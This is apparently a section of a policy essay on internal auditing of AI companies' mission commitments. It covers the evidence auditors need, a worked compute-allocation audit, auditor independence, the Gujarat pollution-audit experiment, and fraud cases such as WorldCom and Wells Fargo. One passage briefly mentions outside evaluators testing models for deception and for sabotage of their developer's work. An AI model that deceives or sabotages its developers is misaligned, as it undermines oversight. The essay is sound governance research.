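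OpenAI offered $266,000 to $295,000 a year, plus shares, for its operations and compliance post. Six people at about $280,000 each would cost $1.7 million in salaries. Outside specialists, benefits and shares might double or triple that, and safety researchers may expect higher salaries. A company that spends billions on computing could still easily afford it. The auditors would also need time to question researchers and executives, and that time is scarcer than money.

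### What the auditors need to see

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four types, and Gomez and colleagues use the same four. *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company means to govern itself. *Procedural* information, such as written procedures and system documentation, describes how its policies are supposed to work. *Operational* information, such as interviews, messages and incident records, shows what people actually do. *Technical* information includes system logs, test results and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and what a thief would most want to steal).

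More sensitive evidence generally supports stronger conclusions. Auditors who see only charts and procedures can tell the board that the company has a sensible rule, but not that anyone follows it. Auditing standards distinguish *reasonable assurance*, which needs enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from *limited assurance*, which needs less. Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors who cannot get technical evidence should say that they offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions.

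Gomez and colleagues list the evidence needed for an audit of catastrophic risk. A mission auditor would also want some of it, such as unredacted board minutes, which could show whether the company released a model despite unresolved objections. The list does not cover pay, lobbying or how the company divides its computing power, all of which can shift a company's priorities. The table sets out what a mission auditor might ask for.

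| Evidence | What it could reveal | How auditors could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by each project | Whether safety work got the share it was promised | Read-only access to logs, with project details hidden at first |
| Pay and promotion criteria | Whether staff gain by shipping on time and lose by raising problems | Full criteria; individual decisions with names removed |
| Lobbying letters, draft bills and payments to trade groups | Whether private positions match public ones | Copies from the policy team, checked against payment records |
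| Waived or shortened reviews | Whether some products or managers get waivers more often | A complete register; dangerous technical details in a secure room |
| Board papers and their earlier drafts | Whether warnings disappeared before the papers reached directors | A secure room, without redactions |

Drafts of board papers may be the most revealing documents. If a safety team wrote that a test was "inconclusive" and directors read that it "raised no concerns", the auditor could trace who changed the wording and why.

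Gomez and colleagues propose protecting secrets through *tiered access*, in which each auditor sees only what their task requires. General auditors could read policies and finance records on ordinary company computers. Technical specialists could examine model weights or details of security incidents in a *clean room*, a closed computer system from which they could not copy, photograph or send anything. They would have to view the most dangerous material in person at the company's headquarters. A mission auditor would rarely need to see the weights.

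Developers have already given outsiders some limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, with limits on time and the number of queries. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, relying mostly on interviews and written answers, and judged where the evidence was strong or weak. Both reviews concerned models, so they are weak evidence that a company would be as open about its lobbying or promotion decisions, which could embarrass the executives who grant the access.

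The security worry has some basis. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year across the companies studied. The count would miss any incidents that stayed secret, and it covers third parties in general, not auditors specifically. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting auditors as they would vet employees and by logging every file they open.

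An executive who could read those logs would learn which decisions the auditors were investigating, and perhaps which employee had tipped them off. To prevent this, security staff could keep the logs sealed and open them only if they suspected a leak and the audit committee consented.

If managers refuse to hand something over, the auditor should tell the board exactly what is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes "AI Assurance Levels" meant to clarify what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. An internal auditor could likewise state the assumptions behind its findings. For example, "We found no private lobbying against the company's public position" means much less if the reader has to assume that the policy team handed over every letter.

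### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised to use at least 10% of its research computing power for safety research. The chief audit executive begins with a list of risks to the mission, ranked by likelihood and seriousness. One risk is that product deadlines will divert computing power from safety work. She uses the method that Gomez and colleagues describe to trace how that could happen, from a sales forecast to a request for more chips to the weekly meeting where managers divide them up. She then marks the points where a rule or a person should prevent it. She proposes an 80-day audit of those points, and the board approves it as part of the annual plan.

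The promise does not define "safety research", so the board also approves a definition before anyone looks at the data. The definition covers work whose main purpose is to find or reduce risks of serious harm.

**Interviews.** The auditors first ask the staff who allocate computing power to walk them through one request from start to finish. They then choose 15 researchers themselves and interview them in private. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. They also cite a study which found that people may be dishonest as a group when they share the reward, a concern at companies whose staff own shares. The auditors therefore explain what employees may legally tell them and leave names out of their notes. One researcher says that her team stopped asking for large experiments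 in the spring because it was always turned down. The auditors could not have learned this from the logs, which contain only the requests people made.

The annual plan reserves 12% of research computing power for safety, well above the promised share. But minutes from weekly meetings show that managers lent part of that 12% to a product launch three times.

**Tests.** The system logs show that projects labelled "safety" used only 9%. To check the labels, the auditors sample 200 computing jobs from those projects, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. A safety researcher on the audit team judges the purpose of each job without knowing who ran it. She decides that 40, or 20%, were mainly product work, such as making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. Removing a fifth of the 9% leaves 7.2%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly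 be anywhere from about 6.7% to 7.7%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Mistaken judgements about what counts as safety could explain it, so a second researcher independently checks some of the jobs.

The auditors also examine the decisions. They find 19 cases that year in which a safety team and a product team wanted the same chips, and the product team got them in 16. That count proves little, because the product requests may have been more urgent. For each case, the auditors establish who decided, what they knew and whether they considered alternatives, such as renting more computing power. Managers had justified the three loans by saying that the launch could not slip. The commercial specialist reads the customer contracts and finds none that depended on the launch date.

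Gomez and colleagues suggest a standard form for findings, with a severity rating, the likely effect, a recommendation and the name of the person who must act. In the draft finding, the auditors report that safety research received about 7% of research computing power instead of the promised 10%, and they rate the breach as serious. They recommend that managers get written consent from the head of safety before borrowing from the safety share. They are more cautious about whether the company has drifted, since one unusual launch could explain a single bad year, and they say they would need the same figures for earlier years to tell.

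**Management response.** Managers get two weeks to correct errors and reply. They show that four of the 40 disputed jobs were safety research, which raises the estimate to 7.4%. The auditors correct the figure but keep the finding. Managers also argue that the company kept its promise by *reserving* 12%. The auditors print that argument next to the finding, along with the text of the promise, where the word is "use". If managers then propose to change "use" to "reserve", the auditors tell the board that this would weaken the commitment.

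If an audit finds evidence of an ethical violation by a senior executive, the Institute of Internal Auditors advises the chief audit executive to report it to the board. If the concern involves the board's chair, who at Anthropic is also the company's president, the institute advises going to the whole board.

**Follow-up.** If managers accept the recommendation and issue the new rule within a month, the auditors still keep the finding open, because a rule is not evidence that anyone follows it. Six months later they examine the logs again and draw a new sample of jobs, in case the safety share has risen only because managers relabelled product work. They also ask the researcher whose team had stopped requesting large experiments whether it has started again.

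## What makes auditors independent of management

In the audit of computing power, managers disputed the finding, but the auditors kept it. Real auditors might drop such a finding if those managers set their pay or could fire them.

The Institute of Internal Auditors separates independence from objectivity. Auditors are *independent* if nothing about their place in the company stops them from working without bias, and *objective* if they weigh the evidence impartially. An auditor can be objective even if the chief executive could fire her, and complete job security doesn't prevent bias toward a chief executive who is an old friend. A board can check auditors' independence by reading contracts, budgets and drafts, but it cannot observe their objectivity directly.

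### What a board can check

Suppose an auditor is about to report that the chief executive broke a promise about model testing. The executive could try to stop her by firing her, cutting her bonus, shrinking her budget, withholding records or softening the report before directors see it. To be independent, she needs protection against all of these. The table compares the institute's standards with what a mission audit would need.

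| Question | Professional standard | What a mission audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the chief audit executive? | The board authorises both, after hearing management's views | Only directors chosen to protect the mission decide |
| Who assesses and pays the chief audit executive? | Management, with input from the board | A board committee without executives |
| Who sets the scope and budget? | The board approves the plan and budget | The board approves them, with money set aside for several years |
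| Can managers refuse access? | The board and management should ensure unrestricted access | The board hears of every refusal or long delay within days |
| Do reports reach the board unedited? | The auditor reports results to the board and senior management, and tells the board about serious disputes | The board can also see earlier drafts and who asked for changes |

The standards are weakest on pay. The board must authorise the chief audit executive's dismissal, but management only has to ask for the board's "input" on her pay and performance. An executive who could not fire her could still give her a bad review every year. The institute warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, or on the number of problems they find, which would reward trivial findings.

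A company can also omit some of these protections and still conform to the standards. The chief audit executive, the board and senior management may agree that a condition is unnecessary if they record their reasons and what will replace it. A chief audit executive who feared for her job might agree too easily. A board should therefore ask whether its auditors meet the standards and which conditions the company has waived.

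Directors have other ways to check that auditors are independent. Under the standards, they should meet the chief audit executive without management at least once a year, and the institute considers quarterly meetings better. The executive must confirm the team's independence to the board every year and report any incident that threatened it. An outside assessor must also review the team at least every five years and send the full results directly to the board. An AI company could replace its models several times between these outside reviews.

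The chief audit executive reports findings to the board but usually answers to an executive on everyday matters such as expenses. The institute prefers that executive to be the chief executive. One of its examples of impaired independence is an auditor who audits the treasury while answering to the finance chief, who runs it. OpenAI's job listings place its treasury auditors under finance but do not show who supervises the head of the team, so the board has good reason to ask.

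### The Gujarat experiment

Rules like these can fail, as they did in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable, and the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements.

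Four economists worked with the regulator to test another system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
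- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these *back-checks* took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

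To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading from the auditor's for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied, so that they could compare different pollutants. They then averaged the scores for water and air separately, and averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the engineers on average, and a negative score meant the auditor reported too little pollution.

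Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of particle readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

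The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the new one removed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining. Comparing each firm's readings with the engineers' also suggested an improvement, but that result was less certain.

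About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system explain part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

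### What carries over to a mission audit

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped, because the pollution auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. That comparison is weaker than the main experiment, since every auditor in the new system moved to accuracy pay at the same time.

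The researchers argue that higher pay, checks and an end to competing for clients depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings, and those who face checks still gain from seeming lenient if they compete for clients. A study they cite, by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, supports the first point. It found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

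The findings attracted interest from officials. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the researchers promoted the evidence to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. But official interest does not replicate the findings, which come from a two-year experiment in one industry-heavy state. The researchers warn that the results might fade if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

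Internal auditors at AI companies would differ from the Gujarat auditors in two ways that matter. The Gujarat auditors were outside firms looking for repeat business, whereas an internal auditor depends on one employer for her whole income, so she may have more to lose from a single unwelcome report. Her findings are also harder to check, because an engineer can measure a plant's pollution again, but nobody can measure whether a commercial deal served humanity.

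Back-checks would therefore suit only the factual tests in a mission audit. A second team could repeat a random fifth of these tests after the auditors had sealed their results. In the audit of computing power, it would reclassify 40 of the 200 sampled jobs without seeing the first answers. The board could reward auditors for accuracy on such tests. It should not reward them for agreeing with a second team about what the mission means, because they would learn to guess what that team thought.

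An AI company also could not assign itself a new chief auditor at random each year, because each one would need time to learn how the company worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings for this reason. The company could still follow the principle behind random assignment, which is that the people being audited do not choose the auditor.

### Pressure, careers and skill

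The capture Schuett warns about can happen without anyone breaking a rule or making an open threat. An executive might ask whether a finding is "really ready for the board", or send the draft back with twenty questions two days before the directors meet.

The Institute of Internal Auditors counts pressure to suppress or change a finding as a threat to independence and requires the chief audit executive to report it to the board. But an auditor who gave in to pressure has a reason not to report it. A dated record of each draft, with the name of anyone who requested a change, would let directors check for this pressure without relying on the auditor. Many changes would be honest corrections, so directors would need to look for warnings that became weaker without new evidence.

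Ambition can have the same effect without any pressure. Where internal auditors often move into management, an auditor may be examining her next boss. Her position resembles that of a Gujarat audit firm that wanted a plant to hire it again. The institute's 12-month cooling-off rule does not solve this, because it covers jobs auditors have left rather than jobs they hope to get.

Career incentives can also favour honesty. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's old market. The same reputation would help an auditor at an AI company if her next employer wanted a strict auditor, but it would hurt her if every likely employer wanted a lenient one.

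Independence is also of little use without skill. Schuett cites a 2016 paper by Abbott and colleagues on the "joint importance of independence and competence" in internal audit. Both matter because an auditor has to spot a problem and then be willing to report it. Suppose an expert auditor would spot 80% of serious problems but, fearing for her job, would report only half of them. The board would hear about 40% of the problems from her. It would hear about only 20% from a fully protected novice who spotted 20% and reported them all.

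A strict ban on conflicts of interest can gain a company almost nothing if it excludes too many experts. Suppose auditors spot 80% of problems and report half of those, so the board hears about 40%. If a ban raised the share reported to 90% but cut the share spotted to 45%, the board would hear about 40.5%. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is real because few people know both AI and auditing.

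### Pay, shares and the next job

Employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's auditors, often receive part of their pay in shares. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns that investments may create real or apparent conflicts of interest. Suppose an auditor earns $280,000 a year and holds $1 million in her employer's shares. If her finding delayed an important model and the share price fell by 5%, she would lose $50,000, or more than two months' salary.

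Paying auditors only in cash would remove this conflict, and a large AI company could easily afford it. Auditors recruited from other teams would also have to sell the shares they already owned, which may be difficult if the company is not yet listed. Cash pay would not change auditors' social ties at the company or whose approval they wanted. Still, it is probably the simplest remedy, and a board could check it by reading the auditors' contracts and the share register.

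The small labour market is harder to fix. An auditor who leaves a leading AI company will probably look for work at a rival, at a research group that needs access to the companies' models, or at the company she has just audited. Limiting the chief audit executive to a single six-year term would help with part of this problem, because she would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. The board could still dismiss her for misconduct or incompetence, but would have to give written reasons.

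A fixed term would not stop the head of the audit team from worrying about her next job. The company could bar her from joining its management for two years after she left and pay her salary during that time, which would cost $560,000 at the salary above. This rule should probably apply only to the head of the team. A total ban would discourage the technical staff the team most needs from joining, so junior auditors could return to research, but not to a group they had recently audited.

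AI companies could also review one another's auditors. Under the institute's standards, two organisations that review each other do not count as independent, but a rotation among three or more may qualify. For example, Anthropic's auditors could review Google's, Google's could review OpenAI's, and OpenAI's could review Anthropic's, so that no team would judge its own reviewer. The reviewers would understand the technology, but rivals would be reluctant to share secrets, and all three companies might prefer a lenient standard.

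### Who can dismiss the auditor

At most companies, board control over the chief auditor's dismissal is enough to protect her independence. But at an AI company run by its founders, the board may include the people she most needs protection from. Gomez and colleagues note that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Staff may treat a question about a founder's decision as disloyalty, and an auditor would feel that pressure even if nobody could fire her.

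One remedy is to let only mission-appointed directors dismiss the auditor. At Anthropic, these would be the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, so neither of the two co-founders on the board would have a vote. This would be an improvement, but the decision would rest with at most four people, or three whenever a seat was empty, and would depend on how well the trustees had chosen them. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

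The same rule would achieve nothing at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, including those who sit on both boards. OpenAI would need to give the power to Foundation directors who do not help run the business. Zico Kolter clearly qualifies, and Paul Christiano might, as a non-voting observer. Two people are too few for a decision that may be bitterly contested, so the Foundation would need to appoint more directors without a commercial role.

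OpenAI could make this change within existing professional standards by naming a committee of the Foundation as the auditor's board. Where an organisation has more than one governing body, the Institute of Internal Auditors uses "board" to mean whichever body has the authority to oversee internal audit. Google has no mission-appointed directors, so the nearest equivalent would be the independent members of Alphabet's audit committee, whose job is to protect shareholders.

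### A separate fund

Executives who cannot dismiss an auditor may still be able to cut her team's budget. A company could prevent this by funding several years of audits in advance. On the earlier estimate, a mission audit team might cost about $5 million a year, so a fund for a six-year term would need about $30 million. The mission-appointed directors or trustees would control the fund, and executives could not reduce it after an unwelcome report.

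When the fund eventually needed refilling, executives might threaten to refuse. The company could weaken that threat by topping up the fund every year, so that it always held enough for several years of audits. If executives then refused a top-up, the auditor would have time to tell the board before she had to cut any work.

Auditors' independence also depends on where their funding comes from. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants had no control over it. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for an audit of OpenAI, the funding would be less separate from the company than it looked, because the Foundation's wealth falls when its stake in OpenAI loses value. This conflict of interest is weaker than an executive's, since the Foundation exists to serve the mission, and paying for the audit in advance would reduce it further.

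Companies would have to adopt most of these protections voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for checking how it handles the most serious risks and to report the results to its board. But according to Gomez and colleagues, the company can decide how to structure and staff that work.

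### A review body under the chief scientist

A former Google DeepMind employee has proposed that reviewers report to a senior scientist instead. The proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, covers a much narrower subject than a mission audit. A seven-member body would check whether a company's government contracts complied with two rules, one requiring human control over the use of force and the other banning profiling of people who are not already under investigation. At least four members would come from AI research or development, two from teams that work on government contracts, and one from outside AI research.

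The proposal contains several useful protections. Members would serve staggered terms, and the company could not hold their findings against them in decisions about pay or promotion. The body would have at least four full-time staff. Before cutting its budget or changing its powers, managers would have to give the company's AI employees 30 days' notice and details of any unresolved findings. A member who resigned over the handling of a finding could tell those employees so without asking permission.

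The reporting line makes the members less independent of management. The chief scientist would appoint them, could remove any of them by giving a written explanation, and could let a contract proceed despite their objections. A finding would reach the board only if the company's leaders had overridden it and at least six of the seven members still supported it, or five if it concerned the use of force. Only five members would have no career stake in defence revenue, so a finding about profiling could reach the board only if at least one member from the contracts side supported it.

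Even that route to the board might be dropped, because the proposal includes it partly as something to give up in negotiations. Without it, directors might never learn that the chief scientist had rejected a serious warning. A company lawyer would also attend every discussion so that legal privilege protected the records, and only the company's general counsel could waive that privilege.

The company would benefit in some ways in return. A chief scientist can understand a technical objection quickly, and researchers may speak more freely to colleagues than to auditors. Executives might also accept reviews more readily because they would normally take only ten working days. The proposal also relies on employees to do some of the board's job. Every year, AI staff would see how many times leaders had overruled the body, but not the findings.

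Employees may not be a reliable substitute for a board. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's staff revolted when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Staff who owned shares or admired their chief executive might not object to a high number of overrulings. The proposed body would be useful as an expert support team whose work a mission auditor could examine. To serve as the auditor itself, it would need the right to send any finding directly to the board, with the chief scientist's reply attached.

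### Whether believers make better auditors

Someone who joined an AI company because she believed in its mission might dispute the assumption behind all these remedies, that distance from the company makes an auditor more reliable. She remembers what the founders promised, and she may notice that colleagues no longer raise objections they used to raise every week. She also has a strong reason to report drift, because she would hate to see the company become what its founders wanted to prevent. An outsider with no interest in the mission might only check the documents.

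Some evidence supports her. The old Gujarat auditors came from outside the plants, yet they filed false reports because they wanted the plants' business. In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit-rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued ratings, so employment by the agency did not by itself prevent accurate judgement.

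But a believer can make a mistake that the Gujarat remedies would not correct. Auditors who invented pollution readings presumably knew the readings were false, and better incentives persuaded many of them to stop. A believer may sincerely think the company must stay ahead of less careful rivals to serve humanity, and can then see almost any profitable decision as serving the mission. Neither job security nor cash pay would correct her report, because she would already believe it was true.

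A mission audit team should include people who support the company's strategy, but they should not judge the hardest questions alone. The chief audit executive could ask one person who broadly supports the strategy and one who doubts it to write separate opinions on whether a major decision served the mission, and the board would read both. Before looking at the evidence, each reviewer would write down what would convince them that the company had drifted from its mission. The chief audit executive should not choose anyone who cannot say what would convince them.

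## What financial auditing and compliance show about detection

Independent, skilled auditors can still miss serious problems. Nobody has measured how often mission auditors find them, because no AI company is known to employ any. But financial auditors and compliance teams have searched for corporate wrongdoing for decades, and researchers have studied how often they find it and how long it takes.

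### Who finds fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly asks its members about the largest insider fraud they recently investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds. Internal auditors were the first to find 15%, managers reviewing their staff's work found 13%, and external auditors found 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third came from customers and suppliers.

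About 80% of the organisations had an internal audit department when the fraud took place. Internal auditors were the first to find fewer than one in five of the frauds at those organisations, even if all the frauds they found were there. The true share could be lower, because 22% of survey respondents were internal auditors, who may have tended to report cases they had found themselves. But the survey cannot measure how much fraud internal auditors deterred.

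The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. The median cost was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. External auditors were rarely the first to detect a fraud, and the frauds they did find had already run for a median of 18 months.

Frauds by senior people lasted longer. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. That is a bad sign for mission audits, because executives make most of the decisions that could pull a company away from its mission. These figures probably understate how long fraud lasts, because ACFE counted only completed investigations that had identified a culprit, which leaves out frauds that were still running.

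Most of ACFE's cases involve people stealing from their employer, whereas a company may make more money by drifting from its mission. Frauds that mislead investors are a closer match. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). Most of the cases ended in legal settlements. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

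The companies' own governance exposed 34% of the frauds, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, external auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, 7%.

External auditors did poorly even though they could see inside the company, perhaps partly because their clients pay them. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or soon after, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. The auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure to please the plants that paid them.

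### How much stays hidden

All of these figures describe frauds that somebody found. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, started from a simple identity:

*share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud is caught*

The researchers could observe the share of companies caught committing fraud, but they needed a way to estimate the chance that a fraud would be caught. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms, gave them one. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for the next big fraud. The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, because the extra scrutiny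 could expose those frauds but could not have deterred them.

They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, an assumption that earlier studies support. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the normal chance of detection would equal the rate at which frauds surfaced at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if frauds surfaced at 1 in 100 ordinary companies and 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, the normal chance would be one in three.

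They found roughly that too, with a best estimate of a 33% chance of detection and a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate varied from 29% to 52% depending on how they measured misconduct. The 33% figure implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The real chance of detection may be lower, because even intense scrutiny probably missed some frauds. It would be higher if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. The researchers call these frauds "alleged" because companies nearly always settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

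Together, the two studies suggest that external auditors expose only about 2 in every 100 frauds. This rough estimate assumes that a third of frauds come to light, that two-thirds of those come out by some route other than the company's own governance, and that auditors expose a tenth of that group. Auditors also prevent some frauds, which neither study can measure, but a clean audit is still weak evidence that a company has done nothing wrong.

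### Whether better auditors make a difference

Several studies have examined whether companies with better internal auditors behave better. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, scored internal audit teams on six aspects of quality. They looked for two signs that managers had adjusted the accounts to make profits look better. One was *abnormal accruals*, which are differences between reported profit and cash flow that can't be explained by the company's business. The other was a tendency to meet or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with better internal audit teams showed less of both.

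Lin and colleagues (2011) studied *material weaknesses*, serious flaws in financial controls that American listed companies must disclose. Among 214 companies, those with more educated internal auditors disclosed fewer weaknesses, as did those whose auditors checked that managers had fixed earlier problems. But companies disclosed more weaknesses when internal auditors graded their audits and coordinated with the external auditors. The researchers think that education and follow-up checks prevented weaknesses, while grading and coordination helped to reveal them. If they are right, a board cannot judge a mission auditor by the number of problems she reports, because a low number could mean that the company is well run or that she missed problems.

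The most relevant study for a mission audit is *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege 2013), which examines misconduct by top executives, such as fraud and bribery. It combined confidential surveys of internal auditors with enforcement actions and settled lawsuits, using 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. For an otherwise average company, an increase of one standard deviation in internal audit quality was associated with a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the yearly likelihood of misconduct, from a base of 1.6%, or about 30% in relative terms. In a summary for the Institute of Internal Auditors, Ege instead gives a fall of 2.3 points from an unadjusted rate of 9.9%, or about 24%.

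Even a 30% reduction would leave most misconduct in place, and the study cannot show that better auditors caused the reduction. Ege controlled for the quality of boards, audit committees and external auditors, but an honest chief executive might both hire good auditors and commit less fraud. The study also covers only misconduct that came to light. Good auditors might make a company look worse by exposing more misconduct, or better by helping it fix problems quietly. Such results can also be unstable. A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, initially linked better internal audit to more abnormal accruals rather than fewer.

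Ege also compared companies before and after their misconduct became public. Their auditors had been less competent than those at similar companies, and afterwards the companies hired more experienced and better-qualified ones. This suggests that boards thought competence would help, though they might also have wanted to reassure investors.

In Ege's data, auditors' competence was associated with less misconduct, but their objectivity was not. Objectivity is hard to measure, so this may be only weak evidence against designing a mission audit around independence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, the paper by Abbott and colleagues on independence and competence, points out that earlier research usually asked only whether auditors formally reported to the audit committee. Ege quotes a committee member who said that his company's head of internal audit "technically" reported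 to the committee but actually reported to the chief executive. A survey that recorded only formal reporting lines would have counted that auditor as independent.

### How WorldCom's auditors found the fraud

WorldCom, one of America's largest telephone companies, paid other companies to carry its calls. It should have counted these payments as expenses straight away. From early 2001, accountants working for its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, recorded billions of dollars of them as long-term assets instead. This spread the cost over many years and made losses look like profits.

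Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit and reported to Sullivan day to day. Her team mostly looked for ways to save money, while Arthur Andersen audited the accounts. In early 2002, a manager in the wireless business complained to her that head office had taken about $400 million his unit had set aside to cover customers' unpaid bills. Andersen's staff would not help her, so she took the matter to the board's audit committee. Sullivan angrily told her to stay out of it. She responded by looking more closely at the accounts.

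That May, her team began examining the company's spending on long-term assets. Staff explained a large gap in the figures as "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had never heard. One of them, Gene Morse, had worked out how to search the full accounting system without asking the finance department. He worked at night so that nobody would notice, and copied what he found onto a disc in case someone tried to destroy it. He found huge transfers from expenses to assets with no supporting documents.

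In June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. She instead went to the chair of the audit committee, then asked the company's controller to justify the transfers, which he admitted he could not do. Two weeks after Sullivan's request, WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. The company was bankrupt within a month, and investigators later put the total misstatement at about $11 billion.

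Cooper's team succeeded with less formal independence than most internal auditors have today. They had a complaint to follow, their own access to the records and a committee chair who would listen. The fraud also left clear evidence, since the team could check whether each transfer had supporting documents. Even so, they found it more than a year after the transfers began, and other false entries went back to 1999.

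### Why Wells Fargo's auditors did not stop the sales abuses

Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, set sales targets that many of its branch staff could not meet honestly. Some opened accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the pressure in 2013, but the abuses continued until regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016. The bank later estimated that staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorised accounts since 2009.

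The bank had an ethics hotline, investigators who pursued individual cases, risk managers and a large internal audit team. It dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales. Its independent directors later investigated and reported that auditors had generally found the controls for detecting and investigating improper sales effective, but had not tried to find out why staff kept breaking the rules. Each dismissal could look like evidence that the controls worked, even though the sales targets were giving thousands of other employees the same reason to cheat.

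In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Wells Fargo's main regulator, began cases against David Julian, the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, an executive audit director. *American Banker*, a trade newspaper, reported in *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* that the OCC first sought $2 million from Julian, then $7 million after he refused to settle.

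In January 2025, the regulator's acting head upheld a judge's finding that both men had failed to plan and manage the bank's audit work properly. He fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. He also found that Claudia Russ Anderson, a former risk executive, had failed to credibly challenge the bank's system of sales incentives, and fined her $10 million (OCC, 2025).

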